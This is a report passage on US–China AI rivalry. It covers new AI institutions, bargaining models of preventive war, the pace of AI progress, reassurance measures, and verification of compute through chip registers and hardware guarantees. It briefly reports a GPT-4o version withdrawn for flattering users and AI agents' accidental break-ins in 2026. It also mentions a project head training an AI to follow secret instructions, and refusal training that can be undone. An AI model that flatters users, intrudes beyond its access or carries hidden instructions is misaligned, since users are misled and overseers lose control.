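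A universal body would address the right rivalry, but the United States and China would have to agree on far more than they have so far. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside. They imagine MAGIC could grow out of national bans in the United States and a small group of other countries that oversee most advanced AI development. If China were not among them, MAGIC too would begin as a bloc.

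### What governments have proposed

The most prominent new institution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), sponsored by China. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the first signatories, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States is not among the known signatories.

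In November 2026 China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Chinese officials say WAICO will focus on practical partnerships and building AI skills and capacity in developing countries. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists widening access to AI and promoting safe, ethical AI among its objectives. None of these announced aims would pool military capability or put frontier models under joint control.

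António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed WAICO at its launch and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. WAICO is not a UN body, however. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

The UN's new AI institutions have narrow powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. His position rules out American support for a body like IAIGO under current policy and would be hard to reconcile even with Forethought's much more favourable terms.

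Governments have discussed military AI more widely, but mainly to set rules for forces that each state would still command. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how these efforts grew in 2025, with talks on autonomous weapons spreading from Geneva to New York. Agreement has been harder to reach. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed 20 non-binding principles on military AI, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The United States and China both declined, although the United States had joined about 60 countries in endorsing a more modest document in 2024.

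The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the governments' position a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wanted responsible limits but feared that its adversaries would restrain themselves less. A joint project would be a way out, but it would require far more trust than the principles that the United States and China had just refused to sign.

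## Whether a settlement can survive a sudden lead

Both a balance of power and a joint project could fail if AI suddenly made one state much stronger, because its rivals might prefer to fight while they still had a good chance of winning.

### Why speed matters

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a declining state that attacks a rival even though it understands the rival's strength and motives perfectly. The state fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack. For example, if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining power because the United States relied on oil.

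Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. Each values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war gives the winner the entire stream and lowers each side's total payoff by 1. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning now and will have a 40% chance next year.

If the declining state fights now, it gets (0.6 × 10) − 1 = 5. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. Next year a war would bring the declining state only (0.4 × 10) − 1 = 3, so the rising state will offer no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + (0.9 × 3) = 3.7 to the declining state, so it fights. Both states would have preferred a deal that shared out the 2 units that war destroys, but the rising state cannot commit to one.

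The result changes if the same fall takes four years:

| Declining state's chance of winning, this year and next | Value of war now | Most that peace can bring | Share of this year's prize it needs to stay at peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 55% | 5.00 | 5.05 | 95% |
| 55%, then 50% | 4.50 | 4.60 | 90% |
| 50%, then 45% | 4.00 | 4.15 | 85% |
| 45%, then 40% | 3.50 | 3.70 | 80% |

Peace is now worth slightly more than war every year, because the rising state has four years in which to compensate its rival for not going to war. It must give the rival at least 80% of the prize each year until its rise is complete, when it can take 70% for itself.

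Powell (2006) states as a general rule in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. His model also shows that the outcome depends heavily on who sets the terms after the shift. The rising state sets them in Fearon's model, while in Powell's the declining state makes the offers and has to give its rival only as much as war would bring.

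With the numbers above, that would leave the declining state 5 units from next year on instead of 3. Peace would then be worth 1 + (0.9 × 5) = 5.5 to it, and would survive the sudden fall. A drop of about 6 percentage points in one year is enough to cause war if the rising state sets the terms, compared with about 26 points if the declining state does. An institution that preserved the weaker side's say over the terms could therefore withstand a much larger shock, as long as the stronger side could not ignore the institution.

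A settlement is also more likely to survive when war would be more destructive. Powell assumes that fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If it destroys 20%, a preventive attack is worthwhile only when the attacker's chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to make an attack worthwhile. Secure nuclear forces should therefore keep a rivalry stable even through a sudden shift in power.

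Striking first can bring an advantage. A state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which shifts power even if neither side's forces have changed. AI-enabled cyberattacks could create this problem if they worked best against an unprepared enemy.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the approach of superintelligence and argues that the risk of war is significant. Fearon is more cautious about what such fears have caused in the past. He thinks Germany's worry about Russia made it more willing to risk war in 1914, but doubts that this worry alone caused the war.

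### What a balance and a joint project would each have to do

A balance of power survives a breakthrough only if the other states can respond before the leader's advantage becomes too large. They may be able to copy a model or rent more chips within months, but a chip factory takes years to build. The leader can also help preserve the balance. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, since this removes its rivals' reason to attack. European states did something similar when they let rivals take territory as compensation.

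The United States could do the same by selling China more chips as its own lead grew. Chips suit this purpose because a government can transfer them in small amounts. Powell explains that gradual concessions can keep the peace even when they alter the military balance, but a concession that changes it abruptly, such as the surrender of a vital mountain pass, can lead to war. Giving a rival the weights of the best model could be more like surrendering the pass, because a government can't usefully transfer a model in parts.

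Joint control removes the shift only if the members gain equal use of what they build. Suppose two states receive the same model on the same day, but one has four times as many chips to run it. That state can put four times as many copies to work on cyber operations or weapons design, so the project has given it a lead in using the model even though neither state leads in research. The project might still prevent a war, for the reason implied in Powell's version, if its rules gave the weaker member a real say over how both could use the model.

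### How long leads last

Comparisons of public models suggest that leads are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, Epoch had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

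Better algorithms help lagging states catch up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic improvements cut the computing power needed for a given capability by between three and sixty times a year. If it can obtain the better algorithms, a state with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's current model in about two years at the lowest rate and about seven months at the highest.

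A trailing state could catch up faster through theft. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks leading companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run what they steal. Theft would therefore close the gap in the quality of a state's AI much faster than the gap in how much AI it can run.

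A gap of a few months between public models may be a poor measure of military advantage. Companies choose when to release a model, and Brundage recalls that in about 2023 they sometimes held one back for many months. Governments may keep their own versions secret. The state with the slightly weaker model may have more chips to run it, or armed forces that use it better.

How much a six-month lead matters also depends on the pace of progress. A state six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. If progress sped up from the first rate to the second, a rival that stayed exactly six months behind would see a tolerable gap become a frightening one.

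Even a brief lead could have lasting effects. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. The rival might have gained this access during a few months when its models were better, and kept it after the other state caught up.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing process may already be visible, because coding agents are now crucial to building AI. Their role is good evidence that AI contributes to AI research, but weaker evidence that each contribution speeds up the next. The process will reinforce itself only if better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

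Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the current generation took twelve months to develop. If each generation requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. If this pattern continued forever, the entire series would take four years, which is the mathematical form of an "intelligence explosion". If each generation instead requires three times as much work as the last, progress slows despite the faster research, and the next two generations take 18 and 27 months.

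Nobody has settled which case is closer to the truth. In the 2023 expert survey, more than half the respondents forecast at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that good ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks outside the software would slow growth. For example, a laboratory with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for the chips to run their experiments. Rendall and colleagues rank Thorstad's paper among the strongest sceptical work.

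Fearon's 2025 chapter on AGI adds that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. In the terms of Fearon's earlier model, the same breakthrough could therefore shift military power suddenly in some fields and slowly in others. A leap in research could transform cyber operations in weeks, while new missiles would still need factories and test flights.

Faster research could also weaken an existing settlement. Barnett says relatively few people can advance frontier AI today, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. If AI could do their work, rules aimed at human researchers would become much less effective just as progress sped up.

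### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in her volume with colleagues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. They assume the worst and arm against it. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more visible progress would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI existed, it could help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Kreps suggests that governments and companies build separate simulation systems but share methods for testing them.

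We cannot tell from the early nuclear age whether uncertainty or very fast weapons development caused its crises, because the two occurred together. The American arsenal grew from a handful of bombs in 1945 to more than 20,000 warheads in 1962.

Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to see test results, the scale of training or other signs of a rival's progress. She accepts that an open state could fall behind a secretive one. Fearon's example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows why states hide what they can do. Russia was almost certain it would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance. Japan had much better intelligence and an effective plan of attack. If it had revealed these advantages, the Russians might have compromised, but they might also have prepared for the attack. A state with a new cyber weapon would face the same choice, because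 a rival that learned of the weapon could fix the weakness it exploits.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies in a race have less time to test their models, and he reports that outside testing now lasts a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety policies that allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. Brundage expects the same pressure to push armed forces into using AI before they understand it.

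He describes several ways haste could end in disaster, besides a first strike by a state that fears for its nuclear deterrent. One is a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Another is that terrorists might use AI to develop a biological weapon. His evidence of hurried work comes mainly from companies, and no flash war has happened. But the accidental break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make it harder to dismiss the worry that developers will lose control of systems they rushed.

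Part of the disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Even if a twenty-year wait were cut in half, governments would still have ten years to adapt, far more than Brundage thinks they have.

The power-shift model partly supports both. Openness can prevent a war that starts because each side misjudges the other's strength, but not one that starts because both correctly judge that one of them is about to become dominant. In that case, the weaker state may learn from clear information that it has a year left in which to attack. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if rivals advance quickly but at a similar pace, and weakest if one pulls far ahead.

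### What simulation games can add

Nobody has observed an AI race that reached superintelligence, so some researchers use games to simulate one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as governments and leading AI companies, and choose policies and research projects over several rounds as AI becomes more powerful. Facilitators decide what happens when players' plans conflict.

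The facilitators reported that races made the simulated world less stable and that good outcomes usually required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Such games are useful for finding plans that fail as soon as an opponent responds, but they provide little evidence of how often real governments would race. Players do not face voters, lose cities or spend years building trust. The designers also decide beforehand how quickly AI can advance and what it can do, which are among the main points in dispute. Because the lessons come from facilitators' experience, not a controlled experiment, the sessions cannot isolate the effect of a faster breakthrough.

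### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A state that pulls ahead could try to convince others that it will not exploit its lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might promise not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made that easy. They argue that this would serve US interests, since a war with a major rival would be extremely damaging even if the United States were likely to win. They claim only that the strategy is worth comparing with the alternatives.

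Such a promise has to hold as growing American power makes breaking it more tempting, and the people in charge may change their aims or leave office. Visible sacrifices do little to make the promise credible, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifices to appear harmless. It would gain even more than a peaceful one by preventing an attack on itself while it built up its lead. A public pledge puts a government's reputation at risk, but a country that could dominate the world might stop caring what other countries thought of it, and its voters might not punish a broken promise that benefited them.

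Patell and Guest find escrow more promising, in which a third party holds valuable assets that the United States loses if it breaks its word. In the example of the sudden shift, the declining state would keep the peace if it could count on about 4.44 units from the second year on, instead of 3. The rising state would gain about 1.44 units, or nearly a year and a half of the entire prize, by breaking a promise to provide this. It would do better to keep the promise if it had put down a deposit worth more than that gain.

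The deposit would have to stay in place as long as the promise lasted, because a state that got it back could then cheat without losing it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest putting American AI chips in a foreign country while letting Americans use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. But the gains from attacking might grow until losing the chips seemed trivial, or the United States might recapture them by force. To recapture them, it would have to move against the host and the adversary at the same time, which is harder than attacking one of them.

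More conventional measures would restrain a president through American institutions. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, and give Congress more control over first strikes. A law on first strikes would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week, so it could miss an AI-enabled attack that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour. Existing law also lets presidents keep some covert operations from most of Congress. A later Congress could repeal even a well-written law.

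Technical limits might last longer, if they worked. One example would be an "active shield", a weapon that could fire only in response to aggression. An AI model might refuse to help plan an attack, but anyone with its weights could cheaply undo the training that made it refuse. The model would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making an AI's behaviour permanent could just as easily lock in a mistake or a malicious rule.

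Destroying the threatening model would not solve the problem either. Barnett explains that because model weights are so easy to copy, a state that deleted every copy could not prove it had done so.

These measures are weakest against an adversary that is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. Real adversaries will be less sure. Suppose Chinese leaders thought there was a 50% chance that AI could bring such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then threaten China's survival. The overall risk would be 10%. If American restraint cut the last figure to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make waiting seem safer than war. The reassurance might not need to last forever, because China could catch up in the meantime.

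## Whether rivals can check each other's AI without exposing their secrets

Chinese leaders would find an American promise of restraint easier to believe if they could check it. Verification, or checking that a party keeps to an agreement, can rely on inspectors, sensors, intelligence or the chips themselves. But an inspector who can see that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also see how its owner defends its networks. Monitoring intrusive enough to reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

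Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. They think the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it wanted.

### When intelligence alone is enough

In their model, one state might secretly arm while a rival watches it. Under a deal, the first state does not arm, and the rival offers it better terms in their disputes. If arming succeeds, everyone knows at once, but an attempt that has not yet succeeded may go unnoticed. When cheating comes to light, the deal ends and the two states return to the war or arms race they had hoped to avoid. A deal without inspections can hold only if

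δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1, then 0.3 |
| τ | Chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | What the two states together save by keeping the deal | 2 |
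| k | Cost of one period of arming | 0.2 |
| W | What a conflict would be worth to the cheating state once it had armed | 10 more than V |
| V | What the cheating state would get if its rival caught and punished it | 10 less than W |

The left-hand side is what a state expects to lose by cheating, which is the largest reward the rival can offer multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal. The right-hand side is what the state expects to gain.

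The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI. If arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the expected gain is (0.95 × 0.1 × 10) − 0.2 = 0.75. With no detection, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.19. Detection has to reach about 33% before the loss matches the gain, or 87% if the chance of success is 20%. At a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is 2.65 and the loss cannot exceed 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so even certain detection would not make the loss match the gain.

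The last result drops Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short enough that little arming can happen before the rival reacts. Under that assumption, they show that some imperfect level of monitoring always makes a deal possible, provided the monitoring exposes nothing else. A 30% chance means that a state might finish before its rival can respond at all. If AI research sped itself up enough to produce a decisive capability within weeks, even excellent inspectors might discover the violation too late.

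Verification is easier when states gain less by cheating. If the gain in the first example were 5 units instead of 10, about a 5% chance of detection would be enough. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any. Likewise, a ceiling on AI projects should be easier to police than a prohibition.

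### What inspections add and what they expose

If a state can't learn enough about its rival through intelligence gathering, the rival can admit inspectors, which raises the chance of detection. But inspections may also make an attack more attractive to the inspecting state, because its inspectors might learn where command posts are or recruit spies.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 unit every period, or 20 units in total after discounting. War would be worth 14 units to the inspecting state and 4 to the inspected state, so a deal saves 2 units. The inspected state can always expel the inspectors and start arming. If arming has a 10% chance of success, this option is worth 0.95 × (0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4) − 0.2 = 4.55 units to the inspected state.

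The deal must leave the inspected state at least 4.55 of the 19 units still to come, so at most 14.45 remain for the inspecting state. If what the inspectors learn raises the value of war from 14 to more than about 15.2, the inspecting state does better by attacking next period. An increase of less than a tenth is therefore enough to ruin the deal. Inspections can be too weak to reassure one side or too revealing for the other, and sometimes no level of access avoids both problems.

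A state may refuse inspections even if it is complying. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, the watched state keeps inspectors out to protect its prospects in a war. It doesn't need to hide that it is arming, because its rival already assumes it is.

They find the trade-off in three different settings. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him, because it feared the United States would use the information to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies, partly because inspections would have shown how low Britain's military stocks had fallen. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that satellites could count.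 They accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after American officials had devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The Iraqi case is less clear than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They believe the war would not have happened without the trade-off, but a government already trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein might have found another reason to invade. The missile treaty is a more useful precedent for AI. Improving relations between Washington and Moscow must have helped, but negotiators also made the deal safer by designing a less revealing inspection.

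### Why AI is so hard to limit

Almost all military technologies have civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit many of these technologies but not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals much more about other weapons and industries when the technology is widely used.

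They examined 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed over time, and found a clear pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: states agreed limits with various forms of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits but relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft since 1970: almost no limits |

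Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Both difficulties helped defeat three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspections might have settled the matter, but American officials feared exposing other military and commercial secrets.

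Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult. An inspector might need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it guides delivery vans or attack drones, and the same methods might appear in many other weapons and products. They therefore reject the popular idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. A government can tolerate a visit to a nuclear power station because it reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

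Their evidence is weaker for AI than for the weapons in their study. They describe AI as an enabling technology, which improves other systems, and they deliberately left such technologies out of their data. Their conclusion about AI is therefore a reasonable but untested extrapolation.

An agreement could also avoid some of the difficulty by limiting civilian and military AI alike. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers might have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all mechanised vehicles, at great cost to their economies. A cap on the computation used in any training run would work similarly. Inspectors would not need to know what a model was for, but the cap would also stop large projects that had nothing to do with war. The proposals for joint AI development already define forbidden work by the amount of computation, despite this drawback.

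States could also limit behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. Two governments might agree not to let AI agents attack hospitals or power grids, and then watch for attacks instead of searching each other's computers. But they could respond only after the damage was done, which may be tolerable after an attack on a hospital network but not after one that disables a nuclear deterrent.

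### An AI cartel

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe look for a way to make military AI easier to recognise, and they take encouragement from the history of rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles, so American analysts struggled to tell the two programmes apart. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Military planners had moved the missiles to help them survive an attack, but this also made them much easier to count.

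Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to create such differences deliberately by forming an "AI cartel" with common rules for military systems. The rules might require each system to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips, come from a development site with no connection to civilian networks, and produce a record of its decisions that people could follow and audit. The cartel would spread these rules to other states by making them a condition of access to advanced military AI or of security guarantees. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, already makes safeguards a condition of access to civilian nuclear technology.

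Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from suppliers that ignore the rules. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also enforce the rules through customs checks and other means that companies could not organise themselves.

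A state that wanted to cheat would leave out the watermark, so inspectors would recognise the labelled systems and miss the secret one. Special hardware would be somewhat more useful, because an army that had built its weapons around particular chips would need time to change them. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states will want to cheat, and think a cartel could work only if secret leads were short and brought limited advantages. Their plan is therefore better suited to a long competition between rough equals than to a race in which one breakthrough might decide the outcome.

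### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Enforcing a limit on computation requires a way to find the machines that do it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a register of chip factories, AI chips, data centres and some chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen sites to check the register, and the chips themselves might provide further evidence.

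| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counting | Large stocks missing from the register | Secret production, false records and small stocks | Makers keep records, but there is no shared international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Unregistered chips and signs of tampering | The work the chips are doing, and undeclared sites | Feasible with ordinary inspection methods, but no US–China agreement provides for it |
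| Power monitoring | Large sites with unexplained electricity use | Small sites and those inside other industrial plants | The sensors are well established, but their use for an AI treaty is not |
| Chips that prove facts about their work | Training that breaks an agreed rule | Work on chips without the hardware, and dangers the rule does not cover | Some components exist, but an internationally trusted system does not |
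| Chips that need several states' approval | Attempts to use them without permission, which the hardware would also block | Tampered chips and chips outside the system | A design proposal that depends on the same unfinished hardware |

Chip counting would begin with a census based on manufacturers' records. Aarne and Petrie expect most chips to be fairly easy to find, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority in large data centres. But governments could force companies to falsify their records, so the census could not rule out a secret stock. American officials wrote a workable definition of an AI chip for export controls in 2023, but smuggling then became widespread.

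Random checks are much better at finding large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand new security devices in great detail. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 of them, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they had tampered with only 100, the chance would be less than 10%. A register could therefore help reveal a large secret training project, but it would be much less useful against secret use of a finished model, because a stolen model needs only a few chips to run.

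Inspectors inside a data centre could compare the chips with the register and look for signs that someone had opened them. Tamper-resistant cameras could keep watch between visits, as long as the pictures revealed nothing about the computations. But racks of chips look the same whether they are being used to fold proteins or plan a cyberattack. Inspectors would need access to the code or the model to tell the difference, and this is where verification conflicts most with secrecy. A government might admit them to commercial data centres but not military ones. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made a similar compromise, with close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants and much less access to military bases.

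Power use can be monitored from further away. An AI chip and its share of the cooling use roughly a kilowatt or more, so a site with 100,000 chips needs over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Grid records might reveal this demand, and satellites can photograph substations and detect waste heat. But a large aluminium smelter can use several times as much electricity, so a data centre could easily be hidden at one. A site with 5,000 chips would look much like an ordinary factory. Electricity use also does not directly show what a data centre is computing.

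Several weak checks can be useful in combination. Two independent checks that each had a 20% chance of finding a violation would together have a 36% chance, just above the 33% needed in the first example. They would not be independent if both relied on the same false company records.

### Chips that can vouch for their own work

Hardware guarantees are meant to verify what a visiting inspector cannot, without showing anyone the model. Aarne and Petrie propose putting a security processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could certify what the chip had done, such as that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit. Ideally, like the missile sensor of 1987, it would reveal the answer to one narrow question and nothing else.

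The same processor could also enforce a rule by preventing the chip from breaking it. A chip might need an operating licence that expired unless an outside authority renewed it. If renewal required the consent of several states, none of them could keep using the chips without the others' agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider a related safeguard, under which changing the rules would require either agreement among designated approvers or a supermajority.

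Shared approval would partly protect the balance between states, but it could also let a rival shut down data centres in the middle of a crisis by withholding a licence. Even if the rules forbade this, a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism might allow it. An army is unlikely to rely on chips that its opponent might be able to switch off. Hardware that only reports on computation gives less control but is probably easier for rivals to accept.

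Both sides would also have to trust the processor. Governments have reason to be suspicious, because experts have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could develop the hardware together and justify each design choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own processor. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. The two processors would still need an enclosure that everyone trusted, perhaps with several layers from different countries.

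Work on this technology can build on existing commercial security chips and open-source designs, and Aarne and Petrie think states could expand a basic version quickly. But they warn that companies usually rush their chips to market and do not design them to withstand a determined government. Physical protection is also a less mature science than encryption. A single successful attack could extract a powerful model, which the attacker could then run on unmonitored chips. Chips sold before the system began would need a separate register, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt powerful consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers.

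As with MAGIC, better algorithms would make any fixed limit outdated. Aarne and Petrie reply that the largest computers benefit from the same improvements, so monitoring only the moving frontier should be enough. This is a good answer if the concern is which state is ahead, but it is less reassuring if a particular capability, such as finding hidden submarines, is dangerous whoever is ahead.

Even a chip that proved how much computation went into a model would not show how dangerous the model was. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical evidence that experts on both sides can check. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for instance, inspectors measured neutrons to tell banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz find no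 equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a trained model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts generally accept.

### Finding secret projects outside a shared one

Joint control needs verification too, mainly to find secret projects outside the shared laboratory. The laboratory itself would be easier to check than a military data centre, because it would contain fewer purely national secrets.

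Pooling could make a secret project more tempting. A national team that used the shared laboratory's methods would be more likely to succeed, and success would bring a larger advantage if everyone else had stopped independent work. In the earlier example, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% increased the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 33% to 87%, even without a larger advantage.

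Larger benefits for members could offset this. If the deal saved its members 4 units instead of 2, a 31% chance of detection would be enough, even with a 20% chance of success, because a cheating state would have more to lose. How a shared institution divides its benefits therefore affects how intrusive its inspectors must be.

Those inspectors would have to search the places where states keep their most sensitive secrets. A hidden data centre might be inside a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency, so a thorough search would raise the same fears as the inspection of Saddam Hussein's palaces. Aarne and Petrie accept that proving a government had no secret data centre would be very hard. They expect intelligence agencies to help by looking for unexplained buildings, front companies and AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. They also think the computing power left unaccounted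 for could fall to about the level available from consumer chips. That might be too little to train a rival to the shared project's best model, but it could be enough to run a stolen copy.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. A shared authority might employ such inspectors, but members would have to trust them to report violations and keep everything else secret. The UN tried something similar in Iraq, where the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup.

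## Who would command a shared authority, and what happens if a member breaks away

A body that controlled the world's most capable AI would be a far more tempting target than the UN's inspection teams in Iraq. A member or an insider might take it over. Members might vote to block action against a violation, or one might break away and keep the technology.

### Domination

No outside power could check an authority strong enough to stop every rival project. The authority's members would depend on its goodwill, which could end if its leaders or policies changed.

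A member that hosted the authority's data centres could seize them. In the winter of 1860–61, before the American Civil War began, Southern states took over most of the federal forts and arsenals on their territory, where they had more men than the federal government did.

Officials could take control of the authority more quietly. A general who plans a coup needs thousands of people to obey, and some may refuse. The head of a superintelligence project might need only the AI to obey, and could train it to follow secret instructions. The usual protection is to bar the people who train a model from testing it or deciding when to release it. A joint project has an advantage over a national one here, because testers from rival governments have a strong reason to look for secret instructions.

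Forethought adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a coalition's typical leader is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse the AI. The risk of misuse is 10% if one leader controls it, but about 1 in 16,000 if at least six must agree. Requiring six votes protects members only from misuse through the authority's own procedures, not from a host government that ignores those procedures.

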